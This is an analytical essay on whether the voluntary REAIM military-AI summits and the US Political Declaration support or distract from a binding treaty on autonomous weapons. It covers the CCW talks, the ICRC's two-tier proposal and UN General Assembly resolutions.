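# REAIM and the autonomous weapons treaty: do voluntary military AI norms help or distract from binding law?

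## The two routes: voluntary summits and treaty talks

Since 2023, governments have pursued rules for artificial intelligence in war by two separate routes. One is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where states endorse principles without taking on legal obligations. The other is a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Supporters of a treaty include states such as Austria and Costa Rica, the Stop Killer Robots campaign, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of armed conflict. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called for a treaty by 2026.

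The dispute is over whether the summits make a treaty more or less likely. Voluntary norms may get states used to shared terms and practices that a treaty could later make compulsory. They may also give governments an easier way to look responsible, so that a treaty is never agreed.

### Binding and voluntary rules

A legally binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates legal obligations for the states that join it, usually by ratifying it. A state that breaches those obligations violates international law. Other parties can demand that it stop and make good the damage, and they can sometimes sue, but only if it has accepted a court's jurisdiction. Enforcement is inconsistent, and a treaty places no direct obligation on a military power that declines to join.

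Voluntary norms, or soft law, rely on reputation for enforcement. Suppose a government endorses a declaration on testing military AI and then fields a targeting system it has barely tested. Other endorsers can ask for an explanation and embarrass it in public, but the declaration gives them no legal claim. A later government can also drop the promise without formally withdrawing.

Both routes build on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which already requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) write that the declaration, a voluntary text that the United States drafted, adds no obligations, but that the fundamental principles of the law of armed conflict are customary law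 and apply to every state. When a voluntary document calls for compliance with that law, it restates a duty that states already have. The treaty campaign wants to add new, more specific duties.

### Autonomous weapons and the wider field

Military AI means any military use of AI, including autonomous weapons. Steene and Jenks, both advisers in the US defence establishment, list payroll, recruitment and intelligence analysis alongside weapons. The case that causes the most trouble lies between these uses and autonomous weapons. Software at a headquarters might comb through drone video and intercepted calls and produce a ranked list of buildings to strike, which an officer reads before ordering an attack. That software is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. If the same software were aboard a drone that attacked whatever it picked, without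 an officer's decision, the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

The difference can be small in practice. An officer with a long list and very little time may approve whatever the software suggests. This is usually called automation bias, which Steene and Jenks describe as over-trusting a machine and reflexively agreeing with it. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could fail to cover the headquarters software, even where the human check had become a formality. REAIM covers the whole field, including that software, while the treaty campaign deals mainly with autonomous weapons. The two routes therefore overlap, but success on one would leave gaps that only the other addresses.

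### Three summits, three documents

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia.

The outcome was a 25-paragraph Call to Action that does not contain the word "weapon" (REAIM, 2023). Its endorsers pledged to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using military AI. They invited states to develop national strategies and principles, and to share good practice. They also warned that adopting AI too slowly could bring a military disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, could cause inadvertent harm.

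Counts of endorsers vary. At the close of the summit, the Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 countries (Hoekstra 2023, *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* put the number at 57 and noted that Austria, Brazil and South Africa were not among them.

Reuters' reports disagree on whether China endorsed the Call. *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, published at the time, included China among the signatories, and so did Lee's report on the second summit, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. But Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote that around 60 nations "excluding China" had backed the results of both earlier summits.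 The older reports are almost certainly right, since Just Security also counted every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia among the endorsers. Waldersee's sentence refers to the results of both summits by the name of the second summit's document, which China did refuse to endorse, and this is probably the source of the error.

That second summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, co-hosted by Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is known as the Blueprint for Action and is more specific than the Call. It lists uses that deserve particular attention, starting with AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat. Endorsers affirmed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and stressed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear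 weapons. They also stated that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation, and that governance should be "flexible, balanced, and realistic". The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) put the number of supporting states at 61 two days after the summit ended. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* reports that 96 countries attended. The United States endorsed the Blueprint.

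Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, some months later than planned. The resulting document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice. States and others are to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, train personnel before operational use and consider naming a senior official for responsible AI. According to the document, decision-support systems, the headquarters software described above, "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". How much human involvement that takes depends on the context, the function and the risks, among other things. Confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information on national policies, are to happen "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate".

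Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. The number of states that did depends on the date:

- On 5 February, at the close, Waldersee reported 35 of the 85 countries attending.
- By 26 February the total was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies.
- By July, the official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), had 45 names. Austria was on it, having stayed off the 2023 Call.

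Late signatures make the fall smaller but do not reverse it, since Seoul had 61 signatures almost at once. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. Both explanations may be true, and the signature counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

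REAIM's own advisers recommended a binding agreement that the states at the A Coruña summit did not take up. The first summit had led to a Global Commission of experts, which reported in September 2025. One of its five core recommendations, RSIS notes, was a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña text contains nothing on the subject, although the Seoul text had at least a political statement on it.

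### The US Political Declaration

The United States brought its own document to The Hague in February 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is separate from REAIM, and neither it nor the Call to Action mentions the other. According to Just Security, the first version had 12 guidelines. By November 2023, the United States had reworked them into 10 measures. Steene, who helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks describe each measure.

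The measures mostly concern management. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons. Each system should have a well-defined use, and its makers should test it for that use throughout its life. Those who use it, or approve its use, should know its limits well enough to resist automation bias. Militaries should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. For transparency, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the methods and data behind a system, though Steene and Jenks add that this gives outsiders no right to inspect them.

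Endorsing states also commit to implementing the measures and to releasing "appropriate information" on how they do so. This is a firmer promise than anything in the 2023 Call, though each state decides what is appropriate. There were 47 endorsers by late November 2023, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023). *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin, 2024) reports that there were 54 when they first met in March 2024, and that Austria was one of five countries due to chair working groups. Austria, a leading advocate of the treaty, was therefore also working within the main American soft-law project.

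### The treaty talks in Geneva

Talks on a treaty have mostly taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text holds general provisions, while separate protocols ban or limit particular weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be added as another protocol, and in 2023 Costa Rica and 13 other delegations submitted a draft.

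The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. A single government can block not only a final text but also the opening of negotiations or the adoption of an expert group's report. The rule also appeals to treaty supporters, because the major military powers in the convention would have accepted anything that passed. Most states still regarded the CCW as the best forum in 2025, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The alternatives they mention are the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, or a process outside the UN, like those that produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions.

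A Group of Governmental Experts has led the CCW's work on autonomous weapons since 2017. For 2024 to 2026, its task was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Such elements would fall well short of a finished text, and the instrument could be a legally binding protocol or a political declaration. Even if the group fully succeeded, the parties would still have to decide separately whether to negotiate a treaty. Their review conference, due in November 2026, would decide the group's future mandate, if any.

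Within those limits, the experts worked in detail through a "rolling text" that their Dutch chair kept revising. Much of the argument was over which weapons to cover. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the description. Most states wanted to remove it, and some warned that it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the description to cover only weapons that identify a target as well as select and engage it, to avoid including guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the scope too far.

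Another disagreement was over whether the law already requires human control. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law implicitly requires such control, while the United States held that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply with the law, not existing legal requirements. A treaty would mostly spell out an existing duty if Austria is right, but it would create a new one if the United States is right, and a government content with the present law would then have less reason to agree.

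### Military AI reaches the United Nations

Until 2024, governments had discussed military AI more broadly mainly in groups outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, changed that by sponsoring UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It was the Assembly's first resolution on military AI. The Assembly was also passing a separate series of resolutions on autonomous weapons, including 78/241 and 79/62.

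Resolution 79/239 kept military AI separate from autonomous weapons. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views with a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Submissions for the resulting report, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025), came from 31 member states, compared with 73 for a similar request on autonomous weapons a year earlier. Bruun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI more widely. This is plausible, since states have held talks on the weapons for a decade and very few on the wider field. The Secretary-General recommended a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI.

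In December 2025 the Assembly adopted Resolution 80/58, again proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea, by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel and the United States among those against. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states and to companies, academics and civil society. According to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026), the exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first of their kind under UN auspices.

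A UN setting does not make a rule binding. General Assembly resolutions of this sort are recommendations to states, and the June meeting was for sharing perspectives. Its only formal product was to be a factual summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs for the Assembly's disarmament committee. The UN does add broader membership, since every state has a seat there, while REAIM's hosts choose whom to invite. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy saw the exchanges as a possible start for a single, more permanent forum. But its *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) cautions that the patchwork of existing initiatives and the great powers' reluctance to make rules together will make such a forum hard to build.

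## Why treaty advocates want binding law

### The Belén communiqué

A week after the first REAIM summit closed, Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons, on 23 and 24 February 2023. In the resulting Belén communiqué, Latin American and Caribbean states agreed to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" containing both prohibitions and regulations. They called meaningful human control essential to keeping individuals and states accountable. Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, analysed the communiqué in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. They read its passage on "developing and strengthening" the legal framework as an acknowledgement that existing law has limits.

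Sources differ on how many states adopted the communiqué. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) and Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) both give 33, though the Scoop article lists only 29 states from the region as taking part. Thirty-three would be every sovereign state in the region, but Docherty and Wareham write of "nearly every country" and "over 30", so "over 30" is the safer number.

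The communiqué is itself voluntary, sets no deadline and leaves open where the negotiations should happen. Article 36, a campaign group that works on weapons law, acknowledged the lack of a roadmap but thought the conference valuable for bringing in Caribbean states outside the CCW. A month later the Ibero-American heads of state and government repeated the commitment, without the word "urgent", in their summit's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023). Their group includes Spain, the host of the third REAIM summit. Costa Rica wanted to move faster. Its vice minister had said, "We cannot wait any longer," according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Later that year Costa Rica told the UN General Assembly that, in line with the communiqué, it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico.

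### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC, which has asked for new binding rules since 2021, has made the most detailed proposal for what a treaty should contain. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it argues that the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. With most weapons, someone chooses a particular target at a particular time and place, but an autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches a "target profile", such as the shape, heat or speed of a type of vehicle. Humanitarian law makes people responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful, so the commander must judge every strike the weapon might make, everywhere it operates and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits keep the range of outcomes small.

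The first tier would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what will trigger a strike, or cannot limit its effects. The ICRC compares using one to blind firing. The ICRC's main examples are weapons with machine-learning software that can change during an attack, and some swarms.

The same tier would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can look much the same to a sensor. A civilian who steals weapons from a base may be a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, but remains protected if it is for personal gain. The ICRC doubts that any target profile could capture such distinctions. It also objects on ethical grounds, arguing in its March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* that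 killing by a machine process undermines both the dignity of the victim and the agency of the person using force. Both prohibitions would cover developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring and using the weapons.

The second tier would restrict all other autonomous weapons:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- **Duration and area:** limits on how long the weapon operates and where.
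- **Scale:** limits on use, including the number of targets it can engage.
- **Situation:** use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Human supervision:** a person must be able, as far as feasible, to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it. Where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The rule on civilians here is stricter than in the treaty language the ICRC proposed in 2024, which referred to avoiding "concentrations" of civilians. An army fighting among scattered farms might comply with the 2024 wording but break this later rule.

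Some weapons in service today could meet these conditions. Ships and vehicles already carry defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, supervised by an operator who can stop the systems. The ICRC's definition depends on how a weapon selects and strikes its targets, so it covers simple devices such as mines, whether or not they use AI.

### One weapon under both tiers

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it has a target and then dives into it. The proposal does not apply if an operator chooses the target. But suppose an army launches one that selects its own target, using a sensor that responds only to the signal of a particular air-defence radar. This munition passes the first tier because its software is fixed, the crew knows what will set it off, and the target is an object.

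Under the second tier, the radar qualifies as military by nature. The army must still confine the drone to a set flying time and area, such as a stretch of empty desert. The drone has a single warhead, so it can strike only once, although launching fifty together would raise the question of scale again. If the enemy has parked the radar beside a block of flats, the army may not use the drone there. The crew should also be able to call the drone off. If jamming could cut the radio link, the drone needs a way to disable itself.

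Small changes to the same drone would alter the result. If it had a camera and a profile for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, it would fail the second tier, because a truck is military only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC points out that fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks. The first tier would ban the drone outright if it had a profile for human figures, or if its software kept learning in flight so that the crew could no longer tell what would trigger a strike.

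By August 2026 the draft before the Geneva experts lacked two of these safeguards. It did not ban targeting people, and it had dropped an earlier limit restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. Under that draft, the drone that hunts human figures would have been unlawful only if it broke some other rule, for instance because its effects could not be anticipated and limited. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to add both safeguards but still called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for starting negotiations. The ICRC was evidently prepared to start from a text well short of its own proposal and push for the rest during negotiations.

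### The joint call and its deadline

On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, endorsed the main elements of this proposal. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, they asked states to start negotiating a binding instrument and to finish by 2026. They described the autonomous targeting of humans as a moral line that must not be crossed. They also feared that weapons which seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians would make governments more willing to fight.

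The deadline gave states about three years to produce a finished text. Docherty and Wareham had argued that like-minded states can negotiate a strong treaty in 15 months or less if they decide by vote, citing the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. But the CCW does not decide by vote, and its expert group had until 2026 just to formulate elements of an instrument. Meeting the deadline soon depended on the group finishing early or on states negotiating somewhere else.

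The ICRC wants binding law soon because it considers the most successful weapons bans to be those that came before armies had fielded the weapon, such as the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. By contrast, states first restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996 and agreed a full ban on anti-personnel mines only in 1997, and some military powers still refuse to give them up. The argument is strongest for autonomous weapons that target people, since the ICRC says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects. It is weaker for autonomous weapons in general, because many are already in use.

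The ICRC also does not want disputes over verification to delay the prohibitions. It notes that states agreed to the CCW's protocols and the Biological Weapons Convention without verification provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward precedent, because the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining it.

Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their call on 25 August 2026. In the text published by the ICRC, they said negotiations "must begin now" and named the CCW review conference in November as the clearest path available. They had wanted a completed treaty by 2026 when they made their call three years earlier, but now they asked for a decision to start negotiating one and set no new date for finishing. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) noted that the appeal stopped short of a blanket ban, which is consistent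 with the two tiers. Nations at the November conference agreed only to more talks and left their legal outcome open, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

### Vienna and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Austria hosted the campaign's largest gathering, a conference in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024 titled "Humanity at the Crossroads". Austria reported more than 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states. The Chair's Summary identified human control, accountability and compliance with international law as the fundamental challenges, along with ethical concerns about human dignity. Austria sent the summary to the UN Secretary-General as a contribution to his report on autonomous weapons. The summary is the host's account of the meeting, and attending did not commit any state to a treaty.

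In its submission to the same report, Austria wrote that this could be this generation's "Oppenheimer Moment". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later pressed for international control of atomic energy. Austria meant that experts are warning of an arms race while governments still have time to regulate, but diplomacy has not kept pace with the technology. It called 2026 an appropriate target for a treaty and said that any further delay would reduce the treaty's impact.

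The comparison with the atomic bomb conveys the urgency better than it describes autonomous weapons. Atomic bombs were enormously expensive, and few states could build them. Kmentt (2026), the Austrian ambassador in Geneva, writes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium* that he expects autonomous weapons to be relatively cheap and to spread easily, including to armed groups. That makes early rules more valuable but also harder to enforce.

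Like the ICRC, Austria supports the two-tier approach, but it would prohibit weapons that target people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This could be read as allowing some weapons that the ICRC's flat ban would rule out. Austria goes further than the ICRC in wanting a treaty to draw on human rights law and international criminal law as well as humanitarian law, because it considers these weapons highly likely to appear outside armed conflict too, for example in policing.

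### What the General Assembly asked for

Austria, Costa Rica and their partners also took the issue to the UN General Assembly. The First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does, passed the first draft resolution on the issue on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Support fell mostly because 26 members did not vote.

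In resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them, and placed the subject on the next year's agenda. The resolution did not open negotiations or mention a legally binding instrument. Members credited both the first REAIM summit and Costa Rica's conference with important contributions.

The UN General Assembly then adopted Resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Members scheduled two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to all states, international organisations and civil society. They urged the Geneva experts to finish their work, preferably by the end of 2025. This time they mentioned a treaty, but only to note the Secretary-General's repeated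 calls for one. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few "highly-militarised states" had forced the sponsors to narrow the text.

The next resolution, 80/57, came closer to the campaign's goal. The First Committee approved the draft in November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The draft called on the Geneva experts to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026 the committee backed a further resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These majorities show wide and steady concern, but they are weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a government could vote for a report, a consultation or more work in Geneva without wanting binding rules.

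Kmentt says the resolutions "democratize" the discussion. All 193 UN members can take part, including those that have not joined the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings. The General Assembly can also discuss arms races, proliferation and human rights, which get little attention in Geneva because the experts there focus on humanitarian law. It decides by vote, so no single state has a veto.

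Treaty supporters have disagreed about how far to use that advantage. Docherty and Wareham wanted to leave the CCW as early as 2023. Austria used the Assembly to put pressure on the Geneva talks, and in April 2026 Kmentt still hoped that the review conference would make the decision. Kmentt had already worked on a treaty that came out of an Assembly process, as one of the architects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. States adopted that treaty despite opposition from the nuclear powers, and none of them has joined it.

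### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of a treaty may still want limits on autonomous weapons. Their main objection is that humanitarian law already provides them. The United States and several allies, including the United Kingdom and Japan, took this approach in Geneva in 2023 with draft articles whose prohibitions were based on existing law.

The argument that existing law is enough has some merit. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military advantage expected. Many states also have a treaty obligation to review new weapons for legality. On this view, an army that releases a drone it cannot control already breaks the law, and a new treaty would either repeat that law or prohibit weapons that armies could use lawfully, perhaps with less harm to civilians than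 the alternatives. The General Assembly recognised in resolutions 78/241 and 79/62 that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. Even the ICRC says that a rigorous legal review should already produce many of the limits it recommends.

The ICRC and Austria agree that existing law applies in full, but Austria says it is "not sufficiently developed" for these weapons. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that, without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views about how these general rules apply". In Geneva, for example, states disagree over whether the law requires human control at all.

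Another concerns the meaning of "attack", the unit to which many of the rules apply. Suppose a commander releases twenty autonomous drones for six hours. States could treat the whole operation as one attack or each strike as a separate one. They could also say an attack begins when the commander activates the drones or when a drone finds its target. The ICRC holds that every target engaged is a separate attack, which begins at activation. Two commanders could follow different interpretations and both sincerely claim to be obeying the law. One who followed the ICRC's would have to be satisfied in advance that each possible strike was lawful. One who treated the six hours as a single attack might weigh heavy civilian harm from one strike against the military gains from the other nineteen.

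Disagreement among states about the present law is a good reason to write more precise rules, and binding rules would be harder for a later government to reinterpret. But the same states will probably disagree about how to clarify the law.

The ban on weapons that target people needs a different defence because it goes beyond clarifying existing law. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations, but that does not mean current law forbids them in every case. In its 2026 working paper, the ICRC writes openly of strengthening the law "beyond existing IHL" (international humanitarian law). A government could therefore accept that the present rules are unclear and still reject the ban. To persuade such a government, the ICRC has to rely on its judgement of the risk and on the moral claim that a machine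 process should not select a human being to kill.

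## Help or distraction: how each side judges the summits

The governments and organisations that want a treaty disagree about REAIM. Stop Killer Robots has criticised the summits and the US Political Declaration from the start. Austria has joined both and praises them. The ICRC welcomed the interest shown at the first summit, but still insists on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

### The campaign's objections

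On the last day of the first summit, Ousman Noor of Stop Killer Robots called the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years", and said it was worse than the position the United States had taken in UN talks. Gizmodo reported the campaign's complaint that the Declaration offered no binding rules and let states develop and use autonomous weapons without distinguishing acceptable ones from unacceptable ones. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch said this was no time to "tinker with flawed political declarations". Stop Killer Robots also criticized the Call to Action, saying it gave a "vague and incorrect vision" of military AI.

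The complaint about the Declaration is legally overstated, because a text without legal force cannot make an unlawful weapon lawful. It is stronger politically, because guidance on testing and supervising autonomous weapons is based on the assumption that armies will have them, while many states in the UN talks were asking whether some of these weapons should exist at all. Noor's comparison also has some basis. The draft articles that the United States and its allies proposed in Geneva that year contained prohibitions, though these came from existing law, whereas the Declaration bans no type of weapon.

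Stop Killer Robots' *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), published before the Seoul summit, warns that states "should not get distracted" by initiatives that do not seriously engage with the consequences of using AI in war. Since the first summit, there had been reports that Israel had used a system in Gaza that suggested people to strike, and that the United States had used similar software to find targets in Iraq and Syria. The campaign wanted governments to say whether this was acceptable and what would count as responsible use, and saw little point in the discussions if they could not. As an alternative, it wanted a General Assembly resolution that autumn to open treaty negotiations, which a small minority could not block.

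The campaign also objected that the Seoul summit was partly an industry event. The programme included an exhibition of military AI, and companies that develop it took part. Stop Killer Robots argued that this gave prominence to people with an interest in selling or adopting more of the technology. The summit's slogan referred to "a safer tomorrow", and the campaign asked who would be safer. The companies' presence makes the summit a poor place to consider whether a product should be sold at all, though it does not show that they influenced the text that governments endorsed.

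Before the A Coruña summit, the campaign went further. Stop Killer Robots (2026) called for laws instead of guidelines and said the "unenforceable guidelines" it expected would not be enough. It wanted protecting civilians to come before the interests of arms developers and highly militarised states. It also wanted the military AI under discussion at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, and rejected any tool that "reduces a person to a data point for killing", which would include decision-support software that recommends human targets. Its campaigners still attended the summit, and its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, described it as an opportunity for governments to take stock.

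### Austria works on both

Austria wants much the same treaty but takes the opposite view of the summits. In 2024 it called for a treaty by 2026, and in the same submission described REAIM and the Political Declaration as "complementary and valuable paths" to understanding military AI more broadly. By 2025 it had endorsed the Declaration and the Seoul Blueprint, and was co-chairing the Declaration's oversight working group with Germany.

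In its reply to the UN's request for views under resolution 79/239, Austria repeated that autonomous weapons need a legally binding instrument, though the request was not mainly about them. For the rest of military AI, it expected REAIM, the Declaration and similar efforts to contribute to a set of agreed norms and standards.

In New York in May 2025, Austria (2025) went further, saying that REAIM, the Declaration and the regional conferences all help create momentum for regulating autonomous weapons, but that "only a legally-binding instrument" could address the concerns about them. Austria did not explain how support for a voluntary text would turn into support for a treaty.

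Austria may also have a tactical reason for its warmth towards the summits. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), draws on confidential interviews with officials from every UN regional group. Interviewees said that states seeking a treaty were trying to keep a small group of mostly Western governments on board. Attacking summits that Western governments helped to found would make that harder, though it is a guess that this influenced Austria.

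### The ICRC, Costa Rica and the Secretary-General

In *Autonomous weapons*, a May 2023 statement, the ICRC listed the first REAIM summit among events that had "demonstrated the appetite for political action" and urged states to start treaty negotiations. But it criticized a non-binding conclusion that the Geneva experts had just reached, that autonomous weapons must not be used if they cannot be used lawfully. The ICRC said this added nothing to existing law because it gave no guidance on which weapons those were. The same objection would apply to much of what the summits have produced.

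Two years later, the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) allowed for reinforcing existing law with new legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures, depending on the risk and the "specific use case". For autonomous weapons, the ICRC still wanted binding prohibitions and restrictions, and it wanted these to be part of the wider talks on military AI so that no gaps opened between the two subjects. According to Blanchard and Goussac, some treaty supporters are wary of combining the two. They think that moving autonomous weapons into a general process on military AI would amount to admitting that the CCW was failing, and that a treaty has a chance only while the weapons remain a separate issue.

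Costa Rica has made no known public statement about REAIM, and the absence of one is not evidence that it approves or disapproves. Costa Rica (2025) has said that AI poses unprecedented challenges to international security, but that is not a judgement on the summits. Guterres's 2025 recommendation that states next set up a dedicated, inclusive process on military AI is not a judgement on REAIM either.

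### The case for the summits

The summits' defenders present them as a complement to work on a treaty, not a replacement for one. In the A Coruña text, the endorsing states describe REAIM as a platform for ideas that "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives" and note the work of the Geneva experts. In their resolution 79/239, the Netherlands and South Korea also call for the two sets of talks to complement each other.

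Their best argument is that the summits cover military uses of AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would not. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, the Global Commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit, observes that international efforts have often dealt either with civilian AI or narrowly with autonomous weapons. Much of what armed forces do with AI falls in between, such as communications and cyber operations, and no draft treaty on autonomous weapons would cover it. Austria and the ICRC also accept that the wider field needs attention. This argument supports voluntary norms for those other uses, but it does not show that autonomous weapons can do without a treaty.

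Another argument for voluntary norms is speed. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that soft law can complement treaties and allow "rapid, flexible responses" as technology changes. It adds that binding regimes are difficult for general-purpose technologies. The same image-recognition model might help a relief agency find damaged roads and an army find tanks, so a treaty that restricted the model would be hard to write and harder to verify. This objection is much weaker against the treaty the ICRC wants, which would apply whether or not a weapon uses AI.

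Defenders also expect the summits to produce common terms and better national practice. The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, David van Weel and Ruben Brekelmans, wrote in their foreword to the Commission's report that the first summit made a "decisive contribution" to starting an international dialogue, and that governments had since taken concrete steps to turn awareness into practice. They wanted a clear, internationally recognised approach to developing and deploying military AI. The United States made a similar case for its Declaration. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported in *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* that the US official Bonnie Jenkins invited all states to join in "implementing international norms".

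Finally, a voluntary text can attract governments that would refuse a treaty. The United States and China both supported the 2023 Call. Many of the officials who spoke to Blanchard and Goussac thought an agreement would make a difference only if the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons supported it. Others did not want a few military powers to have so much influence over the law, particularly because they thought those powers had a poor record of complying with it. This argument for voluntary texts also depends on the powers continuing to sign them, and neither the United States nor China signed at A Coruña.

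### What the Global Commission recommends

The Commission is connected to REAIM, but it recommends more binding law than the summits have adopted. In its core recommendation on human control of nuclear weapons, it calls for agreement "at a legally binding level". The explanation below that heading is weaker, because it says states could pursue the commitment through an international agreement or through national policy declarations, which would not ordinarily be binding agreements between states.

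The Commission is clearer about accidents. It wants states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement that would include some transparency about military AI in peacetime. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. After a series of accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and neither had to give up any weapons. The Commission thinks the agreement worked because it dealt with one specific way an unintended war could start.

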